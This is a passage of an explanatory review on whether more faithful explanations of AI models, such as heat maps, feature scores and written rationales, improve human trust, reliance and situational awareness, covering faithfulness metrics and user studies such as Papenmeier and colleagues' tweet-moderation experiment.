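# Do More Faithful Explanations of AI Models Improve Human Trust and Situational Awareness?

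## The claim and the terms it uses

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that tries to tell people why an AI model produced a particular output. Many models are black boxes, meaning that users can see the input and the output but not the calculation between them, either because it is too complicated for a person to follow or because a company keeps it secret. Research on the problem is decades old, but it grew quickly after 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on it and the European Union adopted a data protection law that many people read as granting a "right to explanation". Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace this history and note that DARPA's programme made users' trust its central objective.

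An explanation is faithful when it accurately reflects what drove the model's output. The usual argument for faithful explanations is that a more faithful one gives users a truer picture of the model, which helps them trust it where it works, doubt it where it fails, and keep better track of what the system is doing. Users then make better decisions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US study of people working alongside AI in military operations, contains much of this argument: explanations improve a person's mental model of the system, meaning their working idea of how it behaves, and the mental model supports awareness and trust.

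The chain can fail at any step. A user can misread a faithful explanation, or understand it and still make a bad decision because time is short.

### A doctor, an X-ray and a heat map

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department is reading a chest X-ray. A model has given the same image an 85% probability of pneumonia. A heat map beside the score shows the X-ray with warm colours over the regions that supposedly counted most towards that score. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) call such heat maps the prototypical explanation in clinical AI.

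Faithfulness is how accurately the map reflects what drove the score. Plausibility is how convincing the map is to the doctor, which depends partly on how well it matches what the doctor already believes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish the two because many papers conflated them.

A real case shows how much an explanation's faithfulness can differ from its plausibility. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) recounts how Zech and colleagues noticed that their X-ray network was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which records the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to walk to the radiology department, so the word helps to predict who is sick, even though it shows nothing about the patient's lungs.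 A faithful heat map of that network would highlight the printed word. Most doctors would find such a map absurd, but it would be useful because it would show them what the network relied on. If the software highlighted the lower left lung instead, a doctor would find the map reasonable but would misunderstand how the network made its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they would need to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. When the doctor feels that a heat map makes sense, the doctor is judging its plausibility.

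Explanation correctness, unlike faithfulness, is whether what an explanation says about the patient is true, regardless of how the model reached its score. If the software adds the line "fluid at the base of the right lung", a radiologist can check it against the film. If the fluid is there, the line is correct, even if the score came entirely from the word "portable". An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect, for example when a model's score depends on a fold of skin that resembles disease and the explanation identifies the fold as disease. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a thesis on models that answer questions about images, warns against confusing faithfulness with sound reasoning about the task itself.

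Heat maps also tend to lack completeness, which is how much of the model's decision process an explanation covers. Rudin prints two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A heat map shows where in the image the network found its evidence, but not what the network did with it.

### Trust, reliance and awareness

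Trust is the doctor's attitude towards the model, specifically the expectation that it will do what the job needs. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Whether the doctor actually follows the model's advice is a matter of behaviour, called reliance. A doctor with forty people in the waiting room may follow a model they distrust, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of decisions.

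Reliance is appropriate when the doctor follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice. To rely on the model appropriately, the doctor needs discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. An explanation that makes the doctor more willing to accept every score, whether correct or not, raises trust without improving discrimination.

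This is why "more trust" is the wrong goal. If the model has misread the film, extra trust makes the doctor more likely to repeat the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg nevertheless describe the aim of explanations for decision-makers as "to increase the degree of trust between the user and the system", and add that the user should get a better sense of whether a given output is likely to be correct. These two aims conflict when the output is wrong, because a good explanation should then lower trust.

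Things other than faithfulness can also cause trust. The National Academies draw on a model by Lee and See (2004), which distinguishes three types of trust. Affective trust comes from feeling comfortable and safe. Analogic trust comes from familiar patterns, as when people trust someone who talks like a pilot regardless of what that person says. Analytic trust comes from understanding the reasoning behind a conclusion. Only analytic trust is directly connected to faithfulness. A tidy heat map in a radiologist's usual format could earn affective and analogic trust even if it were unfaithful to the model.

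Situational awareness is a term from aviation and other fields where people monitor fast-changing systems. The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley in 1988, has three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In our example, perception is the doctor noticing the score and that the film came from a portable machine. Comprehension would be realising that the score depends on the printed word and so carries little information about the lungs. Projection would be expecting the model to go wrong again on the next ward, where every patient gets a portable X-ray. The National Academies report that Endsley later found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. That is encouraging for the last step of the chain, although people who are good at a task may also be better at staying aware of it.

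An explanation may also improve awareness only later. The National Academies committee distinguishes explanations, which give the reasons for an output after the fact, from display transparency, which shows what a system is doing in real time. In the committee's opinion, operators under time pressure will decide mainly from the display, and explanations will mostly improve their mental models for later use. A doctor with a few minutes to study a film could use both the display and the explanation.

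In this claim, "situational awareness" means the human's awareness. AI safety researchers use the term differently, for an AI system's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. The National Academies use "AI self-awareness", without implying consciousness, for a system's ability to track its own performance and limits.

### Kinds of explanation

The experiments on this question use several kinds of explanation, which differ in how closely they are tied to the model.

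Highlights mark the parts of an input that mattered most, either regions of an image, as in the heat map, or words in a text. Feature scores show this with numbers. For a patient's record, they might show that a high temperature raised the predicted risk a lot and that age lowered it slightly. LIME and SHAP are two very common methods for computing such scores. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output, and divides it among the features using a rule from game theory. Both are post-hoc methods, meaning that they describe a finished model from the outside.

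A small decision tree is different because it can be the model itself. The user follows the branches (is the temperature above 38 degrees? is the patient over 65?) and reaches the prediction by the same steps as the computer. The same is true of short lists of if-then rules.

Written rationales are explanations in ordinary sentences. A large language model can write one after giving its answer, or it can write out intermediate steps first, which is called chain-of-thought. Written rationales are easy to read, but they are the hardest explanations to verify. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes them as highly plausible and "questionably faithful". One reason it gives is that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to a record of how it reached that answer.

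Researchers have to infer an explanation's faithfulness from indirect tests unless the model is simple enough to read. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, points out that they rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and it treats validation as an open problem.

### The case for faithful explanations

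Rudin makes the most forceful argument, that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. Rudin reasons that if a post-hoc explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the black box. So every such explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten. The user does not know which cases are wrong, so Rudin argues that the user cannot trust the explanation or the model behind it.

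An explanation can agree with a model's outputs and still be unfaithful to how the model produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a model that used only those two factors could produce the same pattern. An explanation like "this person will be arrested because they are black" could then predict the model's outputs fairly well, even though the model did not use race.

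Rudin also denies that making a model interpretable must make it less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A judge can read the whole model in a few seconds and see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge.

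The evidence of equal accuracy is strongest for data in tables. For images such as the X-ray, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Opponents in medicine reply that a less accurate model harms patients, and that doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

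Rudin's argument about the 90% explanation also leaves a gap in the chain, because it concerns what a user would be justified in trusting and does not show what users do. Rudin comes closer to addressing users' behavior when discussing the "portable" network, asserting that the problem "would never have gone unnoticed" with an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation. Experiments can test this prediction about human attention.

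Jacovi and Goldberg share Rudin's worry about misleading explanations but not her confidence in the remedy. They describe a hypothetical judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on a false account and has no reason to suspect it. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, since a plausible explanation is convincing whether or not the model was right.

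Yet they warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Researchers had treated attention, a component of language models that weights some words more heavily than others, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on its faithfulness. They also think an imperfect explanation can be useful. In their view, perfect faithfulness will probably never exist, and the field should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular use. The 90% explanation might be good enough for some decisions and dangerous for others.

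They add a thought experiment that complicates proving the chain. In it, a system highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon favour the answers with the better-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights contain no information about how the system reached its answers. Better decisions therefore do not show that an explanation was faithful.

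EU lawmakers have adopted part of the same expectation, but their AI Act aims to help people catch errors rather than to raise trust. The Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices. *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

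Neither article mentions faithfulness, and Article 13 requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". One could argue that the articles imply a faithfulness requirement, because nobody can correctly interpret an output with the help of a misleading heat map. Rudin noticed a similar gap in the EU's earlier data protection law, which didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful.

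The requirements also do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley reports that they were postponed by an amending law, which the EU published on 24 July 2026 and which entered into force three days later. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that medical devices fall under the later date, so the maker of our doctor's X-ray model has until August 2028 to comply.

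## How studies measure and vary faithfulness

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing or hiding part of an input and checking whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. Four kinds of test are relevant here, and each has its own limitation.

### Label agreement

When an explanation highlights words, a simple test is to throw away all the other words and run the model again. If the highlighted words drove the prediction, the model should give the same label. The measure is the share of texts that pass:

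label agreement = (texts whose highlighted words alone get the same label as the full text) ÷ (all texts tested)

The comparison uses the model's own earlier prediction rather than the true label, so even a model that is usually wrong can have highly faithful explanations.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, used this test on software that flags offensive tweets. Their best classifier, a neural network, labelled 97% of tweets correctly. An algorithm highlighted the four words in each tweet that most affected its label, out of an average of 14 or 15. Given only those four words, the network repeated its original label 98% of the time. For a "low-fidelity" version, the researchers highlighted four words at random, and given only those, the network repeated its label 74% of the time.

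The baseline for that 74% is about 50%, because half the tweets were offensive and a network that learned nothing from the words would still match its earlier label that often. Agreement with the random words was 24 points above the baseline, or 48% of the possible 50-point gain, compared with 96% for the chosen words. The random, "low-fidelity" highlights probably did this well because four words are more than a quarter of a tweet and will often include an insult. With one highlighted word per tweet, the gap was much larger, at 97% for chosen words and 58% for random ones, but participants saw four.

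The contrast also varied between participants, because each saw one of ten sets of 15 tweets. Random highlighting reproduced the network's label for 53% of the tweets in two of the sets and for 93% in another. Participants in the low-fidelity group who were given that last set saw highlights that were sufficient for 14 of the 15 tweets.

Another classifier in the same study shows a weakness of the measure. It scored each word in a tweet as +1 or −1 towards "offensive", and the total decided the label. One highlighted word reproduced the label 100% of the time, because any word with the same sign as the total gives the same label on its own. But the classifier had counted every word in the tweet, so label agreement shows only that the highlighted words are enough to produce the label, not that the model ignored the rest.

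### Deletion tests

Deletion tests remove the highlighted part and see how much the model's score drops. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out the common versions. Two of them form a pair, where "score" means the model's score for the label it originally chose:

comprehensiveness = score(full input) − score(input without the highlighted part)

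sufficiency = score(full input) − score(highlighted part alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose a heat map highlights the word "portable" printed on the X-ray that the model scored at 85%. If painting over the word lowers the score to 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If the word alone on a blank film still scores 80%, sufficiency is 0.05. Both results suggest that the map is faithful.

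Some explanations rank every feature, and for these researchers can draw a deletion curve. They remove the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to the top L, and average the drops:

average drop = [sum over k from 0 to L of (score(full input) − score(input without the top k features))] ÷ (L + 1)

If the ranking is good, the score falls early and the average is high. A stricter test suits explanations that give each feature a number, because those numbers should predict how far the output moves:

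infidelity = average of (predicted change in score − actual change in score)²

The predicted change is the sum of the feature scores, each multiplied by how much the researcher altered that feature. Lower is better.

The same logic applies to written reasoning. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a test in which researchers find the one earlier step in a model's reasoning whose removal changes a later step, then ask readers to pick the earlier step from four candidates.

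One problem is that a tweet cut down to four words, or an X-ray with a patch painted over, is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the score may drop because the input is strange. Another problem is redundancy. If a model raises its risk estimate when either of two factors is present, and both are, removing one changes nothing, so a test that removes features one at a time scores both as unimportant. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat-map tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, but they do not endorse this assumption.

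### Local agreement

Some explanations are small models in their own right, like the simple formula that LIME fits around one input. Researchers can then run the explanation and the black box side by side. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, do this over the whole dataset:

fidelity = 1 − (average disagreement between the explanation's predictions and the model's)

This is the kind of figure behind Rudin's example of an explanation that is right 90% of the time. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, narrow it to a single case. Their "F-score" uses many slightly altered copies of one input:

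F-score = (altered copies on which the explanation's output and the model's output differ by less than a set tolerance) ÷ (all altered copies)

The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the size of the alterations and the tolerance, both of which the researcher chooses. If the alterations are so small that the model labels every copy "pneumonia", a formula that always outputs "pneumonia" gets a perfect F-score without explaining anything.

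Even perfect fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, as Lakkaraju and Bastani prove with a small example. Two features always have the same value. The model outputs yes when feature 2 is zero or more, and the explanation outputs yes when feature 1 is zero or more. Fidelity is 100%, but the explanation uses the wrong feature. If feature 2 were a defendant's race and feature 1 a close stand-in for it, the explanation would hide the model's use of race. This is the opposite of the error that Rudin suspected in the COMPAS case.

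### Predicting the model

A different approach is to ask whether an explanation helps an observer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should make a model's behaviour on related inputs easier to predict. An observer sees the model's answer to one case and guesses its answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it:

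gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the observer has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the normalised gain is 0.3. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the explanation misled the observer.

The test's results depend heavily on which similar cases are chosen. Changing only one feature at a time misses how features combine, and random edits can produce medically impossible patients. If the new case is too different from the original, the test no longer measures the explanation's faithfulness. For example, suppose a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. Asking an observer whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests the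 observer's guess about the weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues avoid this by using real records that differ in at most two features.

The test works for any kind of explanation, including written rationales, for which the study found normalised gains of 11% to 37%. But the observers were other language models, and people may not gain as much. The score also mixes faithfulness with readability, since a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody can follow scores zero. And if a study defines faithfulness as helping an observer predict the model, the claim that faithful explanations help people predict models is partly true by definition.

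### When the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which three of these measures each rank a different explanation first. A model has four features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Removing both features 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, because each can compensate for the loss of the other. Three explanations each assign values to the features, and the two features with the highest values count as highlighted.

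| Numbers given to features 1–4 | Highlighted features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

All of these results are correct. The numbers 12, 3, 2, 1 give the effect of removing each feature alone. Features 2 and 3 preserve more of the score by themselves than either of the other highlighted pairs, and removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score sharply. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete requirement. It doesn't specify what an explanation should tell people, which can be decided only by considering how the explanation will be used.

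Their main example is credit. US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a relative of SHAP. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method divides responsibility accurately by assigning 2 to each of the first two factors, so a letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If that entry were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

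The choice of faithfulness measure probably matters little for a crude contrast, such as chosen words against random ones. It matters more when a study compares two serious methods to determine which is more faithful.

Researchers also can't judge faithfulness by how sensible an explanation looks or how well the model performs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers to recognise clothing and planted misleading clues, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the type of garment. They tried several ways of guiding the models towards the clothing. Methods that pushed the heat map onto the garment raised the share of the map falling there by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the clue stopped being informative, those methods improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points, compared with up to 4.8 points for training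 on images that showed only the garment.

Neither kind of improvement reliably raised fidelity on a deletion-type test. In one setting, where the square matched the garment 95% of the time, a combination of methods made the model more accurate without that clue and more reliant on the clothing. The heat maps also became more plausible, but their fidelity fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the model. Before training, a map could be highly faithful because it pointed at the square. The images are small and synthetic, and the fidelity test measures only how sensitive a model is to particular alterations, but the results show that plausibility and fidelity can move in opposite directions.

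### How experimenters vary faithfulness

An experiment on whether faithfulness affects people would ideally compare two groups whose explanations differ only in faithfulness, but this is very hard to arrange. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such experiments, treats an explanation's fidelity, correctness, tone and information content as separate things to vary. The usual manipulations change several of these at once.

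**Random highlights.** Papenmeier and colleagues kept the colour and number of highlighted words the same, which rules out some simple visual differences. But random highlights look odd, so they are less plausible as well as less faithful. They are also less useful for the task, because highlighting a likely insult helps a moderator find it whether or not the model relied on it. The study had no condition with plausible but unfaithful highlights, which the researchers list as a question for later work. With images, the loss of plausibility can be modest. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), where people guessed ages with a model's help, random explanations averaged a rating of 4.71 out of 7, compared with 5.37 for good ones.

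**Altered feature scores.** Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used an optimisation program to alter the feature scores. They first recorded how 272 people responded to AI recommendations and explanations in four tasks, including predicting income and reoffending, and used this data to train a small network to predict people's decisions. The program then started from random numbers and searched for scores that would push people towards a chosen decision. It did not use the AI model that the scores were supposed to explain, and required only that the scores add up in the direction of the AI's recommendation.

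These explanations are unfaithful and built to persuade, so their effects show what a skilled manipulator could achieve, which may differ considerably from the effect of ordinary unfaithfulness. When they were designed to produce unfair decisions, people decided less fairly than with LIME or SHAP, two standard explanation methods, though not on every measure in every task. When the aim was correct decisions, accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks, so explanations made without any access to the model led to better decisions than LIME and SHAP.

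Han and colleagues invented explanations by drawing highlights on pictures of butterflies and chest X-rays in Adobe Illustrator. Beside each one they printed an F-score, either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95), after teaching participants what it meant. They told everyone that all the models were 97% accurate. An advantage of the design is that it separates the score from plausibility by pairing high and low scores with both sensible and silly highlights. However, there was no model for the highlights to be faithful to, so the experiment varied a displayed number rather than actual faithfulness. It tests whether people use such a number when they have one. Each combination also appeared on only one picture per task, so a peculiarity of that picture could affect the result.

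**The model's own rules.** Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions out of readable if-then rules, so they could show some participants the model itself, the most faithful explanation possible. The rules used race and gender but left out earlier time in jail and missed court dates, which law students thought relevant. Other participants saw one of three imitations with nearly equal fidelity. The 41 participants, all law students, were asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

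Of the students who saw the real rules, 9.1% said yes. Of those who saw an imitation with 98.9% fidelity that mentioned race and gender, 10% said yes. The figure was 70% for an imitation with 97.3% fidelity that left out race, gender and the two relevant factors, and 88% for one with 98.2% fidelity that left out race and gender but included the relevant factors. Each group had only about ten people, but the differences are very large, and the students' written reasons also indicate that they were reacting to whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

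### What a user can respond to

Users normally see a model's output and the explanation but not the model itself, so faithfulness can affect what users do only through something they can see. Suppose the software at two hospitals shows identical scores and heat maps for every patient, but the heat maps are faithful to the model at only one hospital. That difference could not make the doctors behave differently, because they all see the same information.

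One such cue is how plausible the explanation looks, as with the odd-looking random highlights or the bail rules that mention race. Others are a printed faithfulness score and a mismatch between explanations and outputs that becomes noticeable over time.

One objection is that people use real systems for months, so they may gradually learn from experience which explanations are faithful, even though no single explanation shows this. For example, a doctor whose software always highlights the lungs might eventually notice that portable X-rays keep getting high scores even when the lungs are clear.

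There is some evidence that people use such cues. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) showed people a machine that learned a simple rule over five rounds by requesting labels. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the correct rule. When it gave explanations that kept changing over the rounds, only 12% did. People were clearly following the explanations over time, but the cue they used was consistency, which is only loosely related to faithfulness. If a learner's rule keeps changing, faithful explanations of it will change too, and a program could look consistent by printing the same false explanation every round.

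Letting people question a system may help more. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more participants explore different explanations of the bail model, for instance by asking how it treated people of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The sample was tiny, however, and the interactive tool worked by making race visible again.

Li and Yin's study offers evidence against the objection. Each participant worked through 15 cases with altered feature scores. Participants rated these explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than LIME or SHAP, even though the altered scores influenced their decisions. But 15 cases is a short trial, and the scores always supported the AI's recommendation, which removed the most obvious kind of mismatch. Participants also saw the correct answers during practice, when they had no AI advice to check.

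Longer use would not always be enough either. In the example with two identical features, a user could work with the system for years and never see the explanation fail, because the features always have the same value. The doctor is in a similar position if only very ill patients get portable X-rays. The doctor could notice the flaw only after a healthier patient is X-rayed on a portable machine, and only by later learning that the high score was wrong and remembering what the map had highlighted.

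Faithfulness can affect users through experience if they see varied cases and learn how each one turned out. Most short experiments meet neither condition. They measure how people react to plausibility or to a printed score, so they could miss a benefit of faithful explanations that takes months to appear.

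## What happens to trust when faithfulness changes

Faithful explanations have not reliably raised trust in the few experiments that compared them with unfaithful ones. In a study of offensive tweets, Papenmeier and colleagues found that highlights never raised users' stated trust in the software, and that faithful highlights did better than random ones for only one of three models. Other researchers found that some explanations raised trust even though they had nothing to do with how the model worked.

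### Faithful, random and missing highlights

Papenmeier and colleagues recruited 327 people online and kept the data of the 286 who finished the survey and passed an attention check. Participants imagined they were moderating comments for a youth television channel. They first labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive on their own. Then they labelled 15 tweets described as "very similar", this time with the software's labels shown. The two sets were identical, so the researchers could tell who changed an answer after seeing the software's label.

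The software used one of three models. The neural network labelled 97% of tweets correctly, and the simpler word-scoring classifier labelled 76% correctly. The third was right only 3% of the time because the researchers trained it on reversed labels. Each model came with faithful highlights, random highlights or no highlights, which made nine groups of 30 to 38 people.

Afterwards, participants rated 19 statements about trust, such as "I can rely on the system", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average scores come from *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019), the master's thesis the paper is based on.

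| Model's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.68 | 2.68 | 3.00 |
| 76% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| 3% | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.02 |

With the 97% model, both kinds of highlights lowered trust by about 0.3 points, so faithfulness made no difference. With the 76% model, random highlights lowered trust by about 0.4 points and faithful highlights left it unchanged. Trust in the 3% model was low whatever the software displayed.

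The drop for the 76% model has the strongest statistical support of these results. A t-test on the thesis's averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.001, so a difference this large would appear about once in a thousand studies if random highlights had the same effect as faithful ones. The p-value is about 0.01 for the two drops with the 97% model. The researchers used a stricter threshold of about 0.006 because they made many comparisons, but they applied it to a rank-based test, not a t-test.

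Accuracy affected trust more than highlights did. Without highlights, average trust was about one point higher for the 97% model than for the 3% model. Participants could read the tweets and had just labelled them, so they could easily see whether the software was accurate.

Faithful highlights also made trust less sensitive to accuracy. People who saw them trusted the 97% and 76% accurate models almost equally, while people who saw no highlights trusted the better model 0.37 points more. The difference shrank because faithful highlights lowered trust in the better model and left trust in the weaker one unchanged. This does not fit Papenmeier's suggestion that good explanations may have persuaded users that the weaker model was trustworthy.

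Some of the 19 statements have little to do with the highlights. They include "I have already used similar systems" and a statement about whether the developers care about the user's well-being. These statements probably dilute any effect of the explanations on the average score.

The researchers also asked participants how confident they were that they understood the software, including the reasons for its decisions. For the 97% model, confidence averaged 4.1 out of 5 with no highlights, 3.9 with faithful highlights and 3.7 with random ones. Confidence was highest among the people who had been shown no reasons. They probably assumed that the software judged tweets as they did, and nothing on the screen contradicted this.

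### Whether users followed the model

Besides trust, the researchers measured reliance by counting how often people switched to the software's label when it differed from their first answer. The thesis gives raw counts and rates, so readers can calculate how many opportunities people had to switch.

| What the participant did | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
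| Switched to a wrong label from the 97% model | 4 of 11 (36%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Switched to a right label from the 97% model | 32 of 105 (30%) | 22 of 104 (21%) | 31 of 98 (32%) |
| Switched to a wrong label from the 76% model | 10 of 86 (12%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 7 of 76 (9%) |
| Switched to a right label from the 76% model | 22 of 70 (31%) | 17 of 80 (21%) | 20 of 67 (30%) |

The most striking result, in the top row, is based on few mistakes. A model that is right 97% of the time makes at most one mistake in 15 tweets, and many participants saw none. In the group with faithful highlights, only 14 of 30 people saw one. The row is therefore weak evidence that faithful highlights made people six times as likely to accept a mistake. That result also seems to contradict the questionnaire, in which the group without highlights reported the most trust.

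The researchers report a significant difference between faithful highlights and no highlights. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for that comparison and 0.37 for faithful versus random highlights. In the thesis, Papenmeier advises treating these results with caution.

The 76% model made three or four mistakes in every set, so it is a better test. People accepted its wrong labels about equally often with all three displays, even though random highlights had lowered their stated trust in the model.

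Random highlights may also have done harm by making people less willing to accept useful corrections. With both models, people who saw random highlights accepted about 21% of useful corrections, compared with about 30% for people who saw faithful highlights or none. The published paper gives slightly different rates, but acceptance is lowest with random highlights in both versions. The difference is modest and each person made several decisions, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, obviously bad explanations make people more likely to ignore good advice, and faithful explanations only avoid that harm.

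Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between the questionnaire and behaviour arose because participants were inattentive while labelling tweets and more reflective when they filled in the questionnaire. They draw on a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people asked others for a small favour at a photocopier. The others agreed about as often when the reason was empty as when it was informative, which Langer attributed to inattention. When the favour was larger, the quality of the reason did matter. Papenmeier and colleagues' explanation is possible, but most of the mismatch depends on four decisions out of 11.

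### High-fidelity and low-fidelity feature scores

In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues aimed to extend this work to numerical explanations. They recruited 30 people through their social networks and showed them a model that predicted school students' grades from ten facts, such as absences and study time. Some explanations were charts of feature scores from LIME or SHAP, which the researchers adjusted by hand to either match or depart sharply from a ranking of which features mattered most to the model. Other tasks had no explanation.

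Participants rated five statements about trust after each task. Their ratings did not differ significantly between high-fidelity explanations, low-fidelity explanations and none.

The researchers also report a "behaviour-based trust" measure, on which participants scored higher with either kind of explanation than with none, and the two kinds did not differ significantly. They conclude that users trust both high-fidelity and low-fidelity explanations. However, the measure is the share of appropriate decisions that a participant made when predicting grades for new students. This measures task performance, and a participant could do well or badly at the task regardless of how much they trusted the software.

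The performance result is odd because badly misleading feature scores helped people as much as accurate ones. Participants may have made up for bad explanations by using the model's true ranking of the features, which they were also given, according to the paper's description of the task.

The study is also too weak to show that fidelity makes no difference. Each participant saw all three conditions, so a suitable analysis would compare each person's scores across conditions. But the reported statistics, written F(2, 87), have the form they would take if 90 different people had each provided one score. Such an analysis wastes information because it doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from differences between people. With 30 people per condition, it would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

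In a separate part of the experiment, Wang and colleagues varied how stable the LIME explanations were. Participants saw two slight changes to a student's details, and the feature scores either changed slightly or swung widely. They made more appropriate decisions with the stable explanations, but did not report more trust. Users can see stability, but it is only loosely related to faithfulness, like the consistency that swayed people in the study of interactive learners.

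### When users can see a faithfulness score

Researchers can tell people how faithful an explanation is by showing a score on the screen. In their experiment with drawn highlights and invented F-scores, Han and colleagues asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising a company or regulator on AI models. For each picture, participants rated the model from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend).

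The researchers controlled who counted as an expert on each task. They taught both students and doctors to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys, a similar species, but taught only the students to tell male monarchs from females. They taught neither group to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on an X-ray, a skill doctors should already have. Across the three tasks, this gave four expert groups and two lay groups.

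Experts mostly responded to whether the highlights agreed with what they knew. Sensible highlights raised their ratings by 1.25 to 1.81 points over implausible ones when the F-score was high, and still by 0.95 to 1.47 points when it was low. All eight differences were statistically significant. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats".

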